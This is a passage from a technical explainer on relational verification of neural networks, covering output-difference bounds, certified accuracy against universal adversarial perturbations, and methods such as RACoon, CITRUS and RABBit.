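The exact answer for the running example owes something to luck. If the output layer subtracts the two ReLUs, the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, and the true bound for ε = 0.1 is still 0.1. Now the slopes add instead of cancelling. The lines give

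Δd₁ − Δd₂ ≤ Δx + 0.1,

which reaches 0.2, no better than intervals. The relaxation lets both neurons pass on the whole gap at once, while in the real network they share it, because whichever ReLU is off at a given x passes on nothing. The two lines describe one neuron at a time and cannot express this.

A network made of k of these identity layers still returns x, but the difference bound doubles at every layer and reaches 0.1 · 2ᵏ. Bounding each copy of the network separately with triangles still gives the exact range [−1, 1], and therefore a difference of at most 2. After five layers, tracking the difference alone gives a looser bound of 3.2.

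Paulsen and Wang found the same kind of growth in practice and countered it by giving some unstable neurons a new symbol for their output difference. When paths from such a neuron meet again in a later layer, parts of its error can cancel. In their four-neuron example, this tightened the range from [−1.97, 1.42] to [−1.65, 1.18]. Each symbol enlarges the matrices that the tool multiplies, and adding one in a later layer erases the earlier ones from that neuron's expression. Paulsen and Wang therefore limit the number of symbols and prefer neurons in the earliest layers.

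Each unstable neuron adds its own error, and wider input regions make more neurons unstable. Paulsen and Wang measured the effect on a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, comparing it with a copy whose weights had 16 bits instead of 32. The table gives the average bound on the output difference after one pass, when every pixel may vary by the stated number of grey levels (out of 255):

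| Pixel variation | Numerical bounds (improved ReluDiff) | Sloping lines | Lines and new symbols (NeuroDiff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| ±5 | 1.60 | 1.06 | 0.56 |
| ±8 | 3.80 | 2.39 | 1.30 |

They wanted to prove a bound of 1. From the first row to the last, the region becomes 2.7 times as wide in each pixel and the bounds become about six times as loose. The new symbols without the lines improved on the numerical bounds by a factor of 1.38 at ±3 but only 1.01 at ±8. Paulsen and Wang attribute this drop to the smaller share of stable neurons. Fukuda and colleagues counted unstable neurons in two networks with 2,068 ReLUs. When an eighth of the input coordinates could vary, 17 ReLUs were unstable on average, and when all the coordinates could vary, 406 were.

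When ε is large, the two lines can give a loose bound even for a shallow network with few neurons. On [−1, 1], the running example's output can never change by more than 1, but the lines give a bound of ε, which is too large when ε = 1.5. The triangles, whose bound was ten times too large at ε = 0.1, give the exact answer, 1. SABRE's linear program therefore includes linear relaxations of both copies as well as the lines for their differences, and it returns 0.1 for ε = 0.1 and 1 for ε = 1.5.

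## Certifying against one perturbation shared by many inputs

In global robustness, both inputs can be anywhere in the domain as long as they stay close together. In another relational problem, the inputs are fixed, such as photographs of a cat and a lorry, and only the perturbation added to all of them varies. In 2017 Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that one small perturbation, which they called a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), can make a classifier wrong on most images.

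An attacker can prepare a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) in advance, without knowing which input comes next. Researchers have built adversarial stickers for cameras and music that interferes with a voice assistant's wake-word detector. In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) argue that UAPs are often the more realistic threat, because many attackers cannot compute a new perturbation for every input in real time.

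They define the strength of a perturbation d as the probability that the network gives x + d a different label from x, when x is drawn at random from the data. Computing the worst case over all d is impractical, so verifiers work with a sample. The k-UAP problem takes k images x₁, …, xₖ with correct labels y₁, …, yₖ and asks for the lowest accuracy that one shared perturbation can force:

min over ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε of (1/k) · (number of i with class(f(xᵢ + d)) = yᵢ).

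Requiring this accuracy to stay above some level is a k-safety property. For example, if a user wants at least 18 of 20 images to keep their correct labels, a counterexample is three executions that use the same d and all return wrong labels. Accuracy over the whole distribution, however, is a probability, so in general no finite set of executions can refute a claim about it.

### Two images and one shift

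The simplest approach is to certify each image separately and count the successes. This count is a valid lower bound on the number of images that survive any shared perturbation, because an image that no perturbation can break also survives every shared one. But it can be far too low. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, point out that two images may each be broken by some perturbation even when no single perturbation breaks both. Certifying each image more precisely cannot fix this, because each image can be broken on its own.

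Suppose the shared perturbation is a single number d in [−1, 1]. Call the score of the correct label minus the highest other score the margin, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. A verifier has found that the margins of two images are at least

0.5 + d and 0.5 − d.

The first bound falls to −0.5 at d = −1 and the second falls to −0.5 at d = 1. Verifying each image separately therefore certifies neither, and the certified accuracy is 0%.

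A linear program can consider both images together:

minimise t subject to 0.5 + d ≤ t, 0.5 − d ≤ t and −1 ≤ d ≤ 1.

The constraints keep t at or above the larger of the two bounds, so the optimum is the smallest value that the larger bound can take. Adding the first two constraints gives 1 ≤ 2t, so t is at least 0.5, and d = 0 attains this value. For every d, at least one image therefore has a margin of 0.5 or more, and the certified accuracy is 50%. Banerjee and Singh prove that if the fixed linear bounds imply that, for every perturbation, at least one image is still classified correctly, then solving this kind of program is enough to prove it.

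The program can only rule out that every image fails at once. If we add a third image with margin at least 0.75 − d, the optimum becomes 0.625, so at least one of the three images is always correct, but the optimum doesn't show how many are. At d = 0.8, the lower bounds are 1.3, −0.3 and −0.05, so only the first image is certified. Since all three can't fail together, the certified accuracy is exactly one third. Solving a linear program for each subset of images would also give this result, but 20 images have more than a million subsets.

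### A mixed-integer program that counts failures

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, count the failures with binary variables. Their method has two stages.

The first stage runs an existing verifier on each image. For image i and wrong label j, it produces a linear lower bound on the score of the correct label minus the score of j:

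aᵢⱼ · d + bᵢⱼ, valid for every d with ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε.

A verifier for single executions would substitute the worst d for this image alone, which gives bᵢⱼ − ε‖aᵢⱼ‖₁, where ‖aᵢⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Zeng and colleagues instead keep d as a variable shared by the bounds of all the images.

The second stage is a MILP. The binary variable qᵢ is 1 if the bounds certify image i at the chosen d, and the binary variable sᵢⱼ picks out one wrong label for each image. A slightly shorter but equivalent form of the constraints is

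- minimise (q₁ + … + qₙ)/n,
- with aᵢⱼ · d + bᵢⱼ ≤ M(qᵢ + 1 − sᵢⱼ) for every image i and wrong label j,
- with exactly one sᵢⱼ equal to 1 for each image, and ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε.

M is a constant larger than any value the bounds can take. If qᵢ = 0, the constraint for the chosen label becomes aᵢⱼ · d + bᵢⱼ ≤ 0, so the solver can count image i as a failure only if at least one of its bounds is zero or below. The other constraints are slack. In the three-image example, d = 0.8 allows q₂ = q₃ = 0 but forces q₁ = 1, which gives the minimum of one third.

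With 100 images and ten labels, the program has 1,000 binary variables, whatever the size of the network. An exact encoding would need a binary variable for every unstable ReLU in each of the 100 executions. The smaller program is incomplete, because qᵢ = 0 means only that the linear bounds do not certify the image at d. The real network may still classify it correctly.

### How much the shared variable gains

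Zeng and colleagues compared their method with separate certificates on 100 random images, averaging over three runs. Some of the networks were trained normally, and others were trained on images perturbed by an attack, which is called adversarial training.

| Network | Training | ε | Certified separately | Certified jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | Ordinary | 6/255 | 69.0% | 78.7% |
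| MNIST, 4 layers | Ordinary | 8/255 | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | Adversarial | 32/255 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| MNIST, largest network | Ordinary | 6/255 | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| MNIST, largest network | Ordinary | 8/255 | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | Adversarial | 3/255 | 33.0% minus 4.3 points | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | Adversarial | 3/255 | 0% | 0% |

On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, separate certificates covered 28.7% of the images, so the shared variable added 4.3 points. The gain depends on the quality of the linear bounds. If an image has a bound that is negative for every allowed d, it always counts as a failure, and sharing d cannot help. This probably explains the two rows with 0%.

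Banerjee and Singh tested the same method on batches of 20 digit images and batches of 10 colour photographs. It raised the certified accuracy of one digit network from 38.5% to 48%, but did not improve accuracy on three of the 14 networks. The linear bounds are the likely weak point, because the verifier computes them for each image separately, before it accounts for the shared perturbation. Tuning the bounds of several executions together raised the certified accuracy of one of these three networks from 17% to 39%.

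A low certificate does not show that a network is vulnerable. Zeng and colleagues ran three UAP attacks on networks with different kinds of training. At ε = 80/255, the strongest attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary network to 26%, while a network that had trained against universal perturbations kept 97.5%. The certified accuracy was 0% for both. Only a network trained to have tight interval bounds got a useful guarantee, 41%, and the attacks left it at about 95%. (The captions name CIFAR-10, but clean accuracies of 99% suggest digit images.)

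Splitting the problem into cases, as in branch and bound, can also tighten the result. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) does this for UAPs. In 2026, Fukuda and colleagues still described branch and bound as underexplored in relational verification.

### Strings of digits

The same program can bound the errors in a string. Suppose a scanner reads a string of binary digits, one image per digit, and a fault in the scanner distorts every image in the same way. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions where they differ. The worst-case Hamming distance between the true string and the one the network reads is therefore

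k − (the smallest number of correct digits under any shared perturbation).

Each image has only one wrong label, so the variables sᵢⱼ are unnecessary and a string of 20 digits needs 20 binary variables. If the two images in the first example show the digits of "10", at most one of them can be wrong, and the distance is at most 1.

A bound on the distance is useful when the string carries an error-correcting code. If the code can repair three errors, a bound of three guarantees that the string can be recovered. Current bounds are not always low enough for this. For strings of 20 digits and an ordinary network at ε = 0.1, Banerjee and Singh found that separate certificates give a bound of 19 errors, and the shared perturbation variable lowers it to 18. For a network with interval-bound training at ε = 0.3, the shared variable lowered the bound from 12 to 11, and joint tuning of the bounds lowered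 it to 3.

They also mention bounding the absolute difference between the true number and the number the network reads. This difference depends on which digit is misread. In binary, misreading the first digit of "10" changes the number from 2 to 0, and misreading the second changes it to 3.

### From a sample to the whole distribution

A certificate for 100 images says nothing by itself about the next image. Zeng and colleagues connect the two with a theorem about three quantities:

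- U(d) is the probability that the network classifies a random image correctly after adding d.
- V(d) is the probability that the linear bounds certify a random image at d.
- V̂(d) is the share of the n sampled images that the bounds certify at d.

The MILP computes the minimum of V̂. Let d* be the perturbation that does the most damage across the distribution, so that U(d*) is the smallest value of U. Then, for every allowed d,

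U(d) ≥ U(d*) ≥ V(d*) ≥ V̂(d*) − t ≥ min V̂ − t.

The first step is the definition of d*. The second holds because every certified image is correct, and the last because a minimum is no larger than any particular value. Only the third step involves chance. It says that the sample's certified share at d* exceeds the true share by at most t, which holds with probability at least 1 − ξ if t solves

(1 + 4t) ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) ln(1/ξ).

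Because d* depends on the network and the distribution but not on the sample, an ordinary bound on sampling error at one fixed perturbation is enough, even though the conclusion covers every perturbation at once.

At 90% confidence, t is about 0.28 for 20 images, 0.11 for 100 and 0.035 for 1,000. The proof uses Bennett's inequality with the largest possible variance. The simpler Hoeffding inequality would give slightly smaller values, such as 0.24 for 20 images. For a digit network at ε = 6/255, Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 images and concluded with 90% confidence that its accuracy under any shared perturbation exceeds 84.73%.

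Solving one program for 1,000 images may take too long, but Xu and Singh prove a result that allows smaller batches. The average of the worst-case accuracies over equal batches is never higher than the worst-case accuracy of all the images together, because the perturbation that is worst for the whole set lowers a batch's accuracy no more than that batch's own worst perturbation does. Suppose 200 images, split into ten batches of 20, have an average certified accuracy of 48%. The slack for 200 images is about 0.08, so the theorem guarantees 40%. Using the slack for a single batch of 20 would give only 20%.

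The theorem assumes that the images are drawn independently from the distribution on which the network will be used. Consecutive video frames are not independent, and images from one hospital's scanner may not represent another's. The network must also be fixed before the images are drawn, so its training images cannot be used. Certifying several networks on the same sample and keeping the best requires a correction for that choice. The limit ε applies as before.

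### Training for a shared perturbation

Training can also make networks easier to certify. Certified training computes bounds on a network's outputs over a region around each training image and penalises the network when the bounds allow a wrong label. Earlier methods protect each image against its own worst perturbation, which usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

Training against a separate perturbation for each input penalizes the network more than necessary for UAPs. In the two-image example, both margin bounds are −0.5 when each image gets its own worst shift, but the two margins average 0.5 under any shared shift. Training against separate shifts would therefore push the network to change, even though no shared shift can make it misclassify both images.

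Xu and Singh's method, CITRUS, concentrates on perturbations that break at least two images. Finding all of them would take too much computation, so for each image CITRUS uses perturbations that break other images in the same training batch:

1. Attack each image xᵢ in the batch to find a harmful perturbation vᵢ.
2. For every pair of different images, add vⱼ to xᵢ and place a small box around the result.
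3. Push each box through the network with interval arithmetic, and penalise the network if the output bounds allow a wrong label.

With batches of five, each image gets four boxes, because CITRUS never uses an image's own perturbation vᵢ. Using it would bring back most of the penalty that the method is meant to avoid.

The boxes cover only part of the possible perturbations, so training alone gives no guarantee. Xu and Singh obtain guarantees afterwards by running Banerjee and Singh's verifier on groups of five test images. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. SABR and TAPS are earlier certified training methods for perturbations chosen separately for each input.

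| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Certified UAP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Universal adversarial training, by class | 94.91% | 1.51% |
| SABR | 52.38% | 41.57% |
| TAPS | 52.82% | 40.90% |
| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |
| CITRUS with each image's own perturbation added | 50.24% | 40.06% |

CITRUS had clean accuracy more than ten points higher than the other certified methods, but its certified accuracy was 1.69 points below the best of them. Adding each image's own perturbation removed the gain in clean accuracy, which supports the reasoning behind the method. At ε = 2/255, CITRUS was ahead on both measures, with 83.45% clean and 66.98% certified accuracy against 79.76% and 66.62% for TAPS. Training the 8/255 network took 1,185 minutes, compared with 238 for SABR.

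Xu and Singh warn that certifying a network only against shared perturbations may give a false sense of security if an attacker can tailor a perturbation to each input.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed in 2019, runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, no sufficiently small perturbation can change the result. The certificate holds only with high probability, because the method estimates the vote from a finite number of noisy copies. It applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and each prediction requires running the network many times.

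Several groups have adapted smoothing to backdoor attacks, in which an attacker alters some training data so that a fixed trigger pattern makes the trained network return a label of the attacker's choice. The trigger is a universal perturbation. According to Zeng and colleagues, these methods need access to the training data and work only with particular learning algorithms, while their own certificate needs only the trained network. Smoothing can also wrongly certify a single input, whereas the accuracy that Zeng and colleagues certify is certain for the sample and becomes probabilistic only when they extend it to the distribution.

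Their certificate is of little direct use against backdoors with large triggers because its bounds become trivial when ε is large, but they found an indirect use for it. They adversarially trained ten networks on a suspect dataset, fed each one 100 images of random noise and computed the certified accuracy for each label. Only the attacker's target label had a high certified accuracy, which rose with the share of poisoned images in the dataset.

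## Tuning the bounds of several executions together

The mixed-integer program of Zeng and colleagues links the images through the shared perturbation d, but its linear bounds come from a verifier that processes each image alone. That verifier must choose a bounding line at every unstable ReLU, and the line that gives the tightest worst-case bound for one image can be a poor choice for a proof about two images. Banerjee and Singh's verifier, RACoon, chooses the lines for several executions together.

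### A free slope in every unstable ReLU

The triangle relaxation bounds an unstable ReLU with input c from below by two lines, 0 and c. Fast verifiers keep only one lower line, so that they can pass a single linear bound from layer to layer. Any line of the form

ReLU(c) ≥ α·c, with α between 0 and 1,

is valid, because α·c is at most c when c is positive and at most 0 when c is negative. The upper line is the top side of the triangle and leaves no choice.

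Many verifiers set α by a fixed rule that ignores the property, and Zeng and colleagues took their bounds from such a verifier. α-CROWN, a 2021 method, instead adjusts the slopes in gradient steps to raise the final bound on the output, but only for one execution at a time.

A network with a single ReLU shows why that can fail. It has one input x, gives label A the score ReLU(x) and gives label B the constant score 0.5. The first "image" is x = 0.8, with correct label A, and the second is x = 0, with correct label B. A shared shift d ranges over [−1, 1], so the two margins are

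ReLU(0.8 + d) − 0.5 and 0.5 − ReLU(d).

The shift d = −1 makes the network misclassify the first image and d = 1 the second, each with a margin of −0.5. No shift makes it misclassify both, because the first input is always 0.8 larger than the second, and it never classifies the larger of two inputs as B and the smaller as A.

Linear bounds fail to prove this if the first image's bound is tuned alone. The second margin subtracts a ReLU, so it needs the upper line (d + 1)/2, which gives the bound −d/2. The first margin's bound is α(0.8 + d) − 0.5, where the slope α is free. Its lowest value is −0.5 − 0.2α, at d = −1, so a tool that tunes the first image alone sets α = 0. The bound is then −0.5 for every d, which matches the image's true worst margin but is useless for the joint proof. Both bounds equal −0.5 at d = 1, so the linear program for the pair returns −0.5.

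With α = 1 the first bound becomes 0.3 + d, and its worst case drops to −0.7. This bound is worse for the first image alone, but it proves the property. The lines 0.3 + d and −d/2 cross at d = −0.2, where both equal 0.1, and at every other d one of them is higher than 0.1. At least one image therefore has a margin of 0.1 or more. Any α above 0.625 would also prove the property.

### From the linear program to one formula

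For n images, write the bound on the margin of image i as aᵢ·d + bᵢ. The vector aᵢ has one slope aᵢ[j] for each input coordinate j, and bᵢ is the offset. Both depend on the ReLU slopes in execution i. The linear program for the shared perturbation is

minimise t subject to aᵢ·d + bᵢ ≤ t for every i, and ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε.

If this program's optimum is positive, no single perturbation makes the network wrong on all n images. The program treats aᵢ and bᵢ as fixed numbers, so it can't tune the ReLU slopes that produce them.

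RACoon works with the dual of the linear program, which has one non-negative weight λᵢ for each execution, with the weights adding up to 1. The largest of several numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them, so the minimum of the average over all allowed d is a lower bound on t. For the best weights, this bound equals the optimum of the linear program.

The average is easy to minimise because it is linear in d:

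Σᵢ λᵢ(aᵢ·d + bᵢ) = Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ + Σⱼ (Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ[j])·d[j].

Each coordinate d[j] can move freely between −ε and ε. The minimum puts it at whichever end makes its term negative, which lowers the total by ε times the absolute value of the coefficient. The result is the closed form

G = Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ − ε · Σⱼ |Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ[j]|.

In the earlier two-image example, the bounds were 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d with ε = 1. With equal weights, the offsets average 0.5 and the slopes average ½·1 + ½·(−1) = 0, so

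G = 0.5 − 1·|0| = 0.5,

which is the optimum that the linear program gave. Putting all the weight on the first image gives 0.5 − 1·|1| = −0.5, its separate bound. The gain comes from adding the slopes before taking the absolute value, so that opposite slopes cancel. The one-ReLU network needs unequal weights. Its input slopes are 1 and −½ when α = 1, so they cancel for weights of ⅓ and ⅔, and G = ⅓·0.3 + ⅔·0 = 0.1, as before.

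G has no inner minimisation left, so RACoon can maximise it by gradient ascent on the weights and ReLU slopes of all the executions together. After each step, it moves any parameter that has left its allowed range back inside. Every setting within the ranges gives a valid bound, so stopping before the maximum may miss a proof but cannot produce a false one. The formula also extends to other limits on the perturbation. For example, if the limit is on the Euclidean length of d, the sum of absolute values becomes the Euclidean length of the averaged slope vector.

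### Why joint tuning cannot do worse

Separate tuning finds the highest guaranteed margin for each image alone and keeps the best of these. Banerjee and Singh prove that the maximum of G is never below that value. For any image i and any choice of ReLU slopes, giving image i weight 1 and every other image weight 0 makes G equal to the separate bound of image i. Joint tuning includes these settings in its search, so its maximum is at least as high as every separate bound.

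By duality, joint tuning also does at least as well as a stronger method, the linear program that combines separately tuned bounds. With the ReLU slopes fixed, the best weights give the same optimum as that program, and joint tuning can also change the slopes. Both comparisons assume that the maxima are reached, but a short run of gradient steps may stop below them.

They also give a condition under which joint tuning is strictly better: the image with the best separate bound can be paired with another image so that the equal-weight average of their two bounds has a higher minimum than that separate bound. Two bounds with zero offsets and opposite non-zero slopes satisfy it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The one-ReLU network does not satisfy it, because with α = 0 the equal-weight average still falls to −0.5 at d = 1, but joint tuning gives a better bound there by changing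 α as well as the weights.

### Keeping the work affordable

The number of wrong labels can multiply the work. With ten labels, an image has nine margins, and all of them must be positive. Four images have 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations of one wrong label each, and the exact approach would tune the slopes for every combination. RACoon tunes for only one, which takes the wrong label with the lowest initial bound for each image. It then reuses the resulting ReLU slopes for the other labels, which is sound because any slopes between 0 and 1 are valid.

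The number of possible groups of images also grows exponentially. RACoon limits it in four steps:

1. It runs an ordinary verifier on each image and sets aside the images that this proves. They survive every perturbation, so counting them as correct loses no precision.
2. It ranks the remaining images by how far their bounds fall below zero and keeps the six closest to a proof.
3. It tunes the bounds jointly for every group of one to four of these six images. There are 6 + 15 + 20 + 15 = 56 groups, and each gets 20 gradient steps.
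4. It puts all the resulting bounds, along with the original ones, into a mixed-integer program like that of Zeng and colleagues.

One of the six images appears in 26 groups, so the program can hold 27 linear bounds for each of its margins, and the highest one applies at any d. Certified accuracy is never lower than with the original bounds alone, because those bounds stay in the program and extra valid bounds can only rule out failures. The extra bounds add no binary variables, since these still encode only whether each output is correct.

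The setting of six images and groups of up to four is a compromise. On a normally trained digit network at ε = 0.1, with groups of at most two, using two images gave a certified accuracy of 26.5% in 1.4 seconds, and using seven gave 34.5% in about 5 seconds. Allowing groups of four added at most one percentage point on each of the four digit networks tested this way, so most of the benefit of joint tuning on these networks comes from pairs.

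### Certified accuracy on digits and colour photographs

Banerjee and Singh tested RACoon on the same 14 networks and batch sizes (k = 20 for MNIST and k = 10 for CIFAR-10) as Zeng and colleagues' program. The networks are convolutional, with four to seven layers and between 60,000 and 2.5 million parameters. Averaged over ten random draws, RACoon's certified accuracy was higher than the earlier program's on every network, by 5 to 16.5 percentage points on MNIST and by 3 to 22 on CIFAR-10.

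These gains combine two effects, because RACoon tunes the ReLU slopes, which Zeng and colleagues did not do, and tunes them jointly. Readers can separate the two using an appendix by Banerjee and Singh, which includes a version that tunes the slopes for each image alone and then solves the same kind of mixed-integer program. The table shows certified accuracy for seven of the networks. COLT and DiffAI are methods for training networks that are easier to verify.

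| Network and training | ε | Each image alone | Shared d, fixed slopes | Shared d, slopes tuned per image | RACoon | RACoon time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 50.5% | 54.0% | 5.2 s |
| MNIST, COLT | 0.15 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 72.5% | 85.5% | 2.7 s |
| MNIST, interval-bound, medium | 0.20 | 80.5% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 2.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1/255 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% | 7.2 s |
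| CIFAR-10, interval-bound, small | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 29.0% | 39.0% | 6.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, interval-bound, medium | 3/255 | 46.0% | 50.0% | 63.0% | 71.0% | 6.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI, large | 3/255 | 17.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 11.9 s |

Averaged over all 14 networks, tuning the slopes for each image alone adds 5.4 points and joint tuning adds another 4.7, a little under half of the total improvement. In the row with the 22-point gain, tuning each image alone accounts for 12 points and joint tuning for the other 10. Joint tuning accounts for 13 of the 16.5 points gained on the COLT digit network, but adds nothing on the large CIFAR-10 network.

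A version that tunes the bounds jointly but skips the mixed-integer program comes within four percentage points of the full method on every network. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it certified 57% in 3.0 seconds, while the full method certified 58% in 7.2 seconds.

The clearest evidence for joint tuning is a smaller experiment that tried to prove, for one pair of images on each of four networks, that no shared perturbation breaks both images. Joint tuning succeeded on all four pairs. Separate tuning failed on all four, even when a linear program combined the separately tuned bounds. For one digit network, the linear program raised the guaranteed margin from −0.2 to −0.05, which is still below zero. The linear program fails on the one-ReLU network for the same reason, since the separately tuned slopes leave it nothing to combine. Four pairs are too few to show how often joint tuning succeeds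 where separate tuning fails.

For strings of 20 binary digits, RACoon lowered the bound on the worst-case Hamming distance by 2 to 8 on six networks. The reduction of 8 is the interval-bound result already mentioned. On the network with ordinary training, the bound fell only from 18 to 16, which still allows most of the string to be wrong. The accuracy gains were also larger with interval-bound training, where joint and separate tuning together added 11.5 to 22 points, compared with 3 to 6 for ordinary training. *Scalable Relational Verification and Training for Deep Neural Networks*, by Banerjee, Xu and Singh, accordingly presents RACoon alongside CITRUS, the training method for shared perturbations.

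### Running time and larger samples

RACoon took less than 8 seconds for 20 images of digits and less than 12 seconds for 10 colour photographs, using one graphics processor for the tuning. Zeng and colleagues' program took between 0.9 and 3.5 seconds. For comparison, the annual competition for neural network verifiers allows 200 seconds for a single execution on networks of similar size.

With more images, RACoon can become the faster method. On 50 digit images and the ordinary network, it took 4.2 seconds, while the mixed-integer program of Zeng and colleagues took 31.8. On 25 colour photographs, the times were 19.4 and 91.7 seconds. Zeng and colleagues' program is larger because it keeps the images that an ordinary verifier has already proved.

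Larger samples also matter for claims about the whole data distribution. With 50 images, and after allowing for sampling error at 90% confidence, the COLT digit network is certified at 65.6% with RACoon and 49.8% without it. But for the ordinary digit network, RACoon's advantage shrinks from 6 points with 20 images to 1 point with 50, probably because RACoon tunes at most six images, however many remain unproved.

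### Where the method stops

RACoon does not scale to networks trained on large datasets such as ImageNet, and Banerjee and Singh say other deterministic verifiers have the same limit. It is also sound but incomplete. In the one-ReLU network, the larger margin is never below 0.4, which it reaches at d = 0.1, but the best joint bound is 0.1. No choice of ReLU slope removes this difference, because the difference comes from the upper line on the second image.

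RACoon links the executions through the shared perturbation and the common objective. It has no difference variables and, unlike RaVeN, no constraints between matching hidden neurons.

Splitting unstable ReLUs into cases would remove the error of the upper line. Complete verifiers already do this, but only for one execution at a time. Banerjee and Singh left combining splitting with joint tuning to future work, and Suresh and colleagues did so in RABBit later the same year.

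## Splitting relational problems into cases

Branch and bound can remove the relaxation error that limits RACoon. But with several executions, a verifier has more choices about what to split, and a poor choice multiplies the number of cases without tightening the bound on the relational property.

### What a verifier can split

A verifier can divide a relational problem in three places:

- The input region. The verifier cuts the box of allowed inputs in half along one coordinate.
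- The sign of a neuron in one execution. The verifier treats c ≥ 0 and c ≤ 0 separately, but the same neuron in the other copy usually stays unstable.
- The sign of a difference variable. The verifier treats Δc ≥ 0 and Δc ≤ 0 separately. This settles which copy has the larger input at that neuron, but not whether either input is positive.

Splitting the input region suits networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have five inputs, so halving the range of each once gives 32 boxes, while doing the same for every pixel of a 28 × 28 image gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Rudy Bunel and colleagues, in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), found input splitting inadequate for large networks. Claudio Ferrari and colleagues, in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), call ReLU splitting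 far more efficient than input splitting when there are many inputs, and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses ReLU splitting for the same reason.

Splitting neurons can also give an exact answer, as it does for a single execution. The verifier does not have to split every neuron, because splitting one can determine whether others are active, as *Learning to Split* (2025) explains. In the running example, x ≥ 0 makes ReLU(−x) inactive, so fixing the signs of x and x′ determines the states of all four ReLUs in the two copies.

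Each case adds a constraint such as c ≥ 0. A linear programming solver accepts it directly, but faster verifiers, which push linear bounds back through the network one neuron at a time, need an extra step to use it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how β-CROWN, a 2021 verifier, introduced this step by giving each split constraint a multiplier β ≥ 0. For example, the first image of the one-ReLU network has a margin of at least 0.3 + d. If a split fixes d ≥ 0, subtracting β·d cannot raise this value, so the minimum of 0.3 + d − β·d over all d in [−1, 1] is still a valid lower bound for this case. With β = 0 the minimum is −0.7, and with β = 1 it is 0.3, the correct answer.

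### RABBit: splitting neurons under a shared perturbation

RABBit, by Suresh and colleagues, combines these multipliers with Banerjee and Singh's joint tuning. It consists of two procedures, called strong bounding and strong branching.

Strong bounding analyzes a small group of images together in a product network, which has one copy of the original network per image, and can split ReLUs in any copy. For each case, it tunes the ReLU slopes, the multipliers β and the execution weights λ together, using RACoon's closed-form formula. If the lower bound is positive in every case, no single perturbation makes the network misclassify every image in the group.

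One split is enough for the one-ReLU network. The second image's margin is 0.5 − ReLU(d), so the verifier splits on the sign of d. When d ≤ 0, this margin is 0.5. When d ≥ 0, it is 0.5 − d, and the first image's margin is at least 0.3 + d. The average of 0.5 − d and 0.3 + d is 0.4 for every d. The bound over both cases is therefore 0.4, the true value.

The number of joint cases is the product of the numbers of cases for each image, so it grows quickly with group size. If strong bounding has time for 10,000 joint cases and splits four images equally, each image gets only 10 cases, because 10⁴ = 10,000. Splitting the images separately would allow 2,500 cases each. Strong bounding also proves only that the images in a group cannot all fail at once. Each joint case has its own linear bounds, and there are far too many of these to put into a mixed-integer program that counts failures.

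Strong branching avoids this growth by splitting each execution separately and keeping the slopes of its linear bounds fixed. The slopes come from a run of RACoon, so they already suit the joint proof. For a slope vector a, the procedure uses branch and bound to find a better lower bound b on

margin(d) − a·d, over all allowed d.

The line a·d + b then bounds the margin from below. The search returns one improved offset for each slope vector, however many cases it explores. This doesn't help with the one-ReLU network, because the second image's line −d/2 already touches the true margin at d = −1 and d = 1, so its offset cannot rise. In deeper networks the relaxation error accumulates over many neurons, which leaves more room to raise the offset.

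RABBit passes both kinds of result to a final mixed-integer program. If strong bounding proves that no single perturbation makes the network misclassify both image 1 and image 2, the program includes the constraint q₁ + q₂ ≥ 1, where qᵢ = 1 means that image i counts as correct. If RABBit proves this for every pair among three images, a perturbation can make the network misclassify at most one of them, so the certified accuracy is two thirds, even if no image has been verified individually.

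Suresh and colleagues ran RABBit on batches of 50 images for up to 50 minutes each and averaged the results over ten batches. They left out images that the network misclassified without any perturbation. The third column shows the best result among three verifiers that split neurons but analyze each image separately.

| Network and training | ε | Each image alone, with splits | RACoon, without splits | Strong bounding | Strong branching | RABBit |
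|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1/255 | 62.2% | 45.4% | 63.8% | 63.2% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI | 5/255 | 55.0% | 51.6% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI, large | 2/255 | 61.6% | 54.8% | 62.8% | 62.6% | 63.0% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.07 | 84.2% | 60.6% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| MNIST, SABR | 0.15 | 60.2% | 45.8% | 62.6% | 62.2% | 63.4% |

On all nine networks in the experiment, splitting each image separately certified 0.8 to 28.4 percentage points more than RACoon, which uses joint tuning without splits. RACoon needs only seconds, while the splitting verifiers could run for up to 50 minutes. RABBit added a further 0.6 to 4.8 points by linking the images. On ordinary networks, most of the improvement over RACoon therefore comes from splitting.

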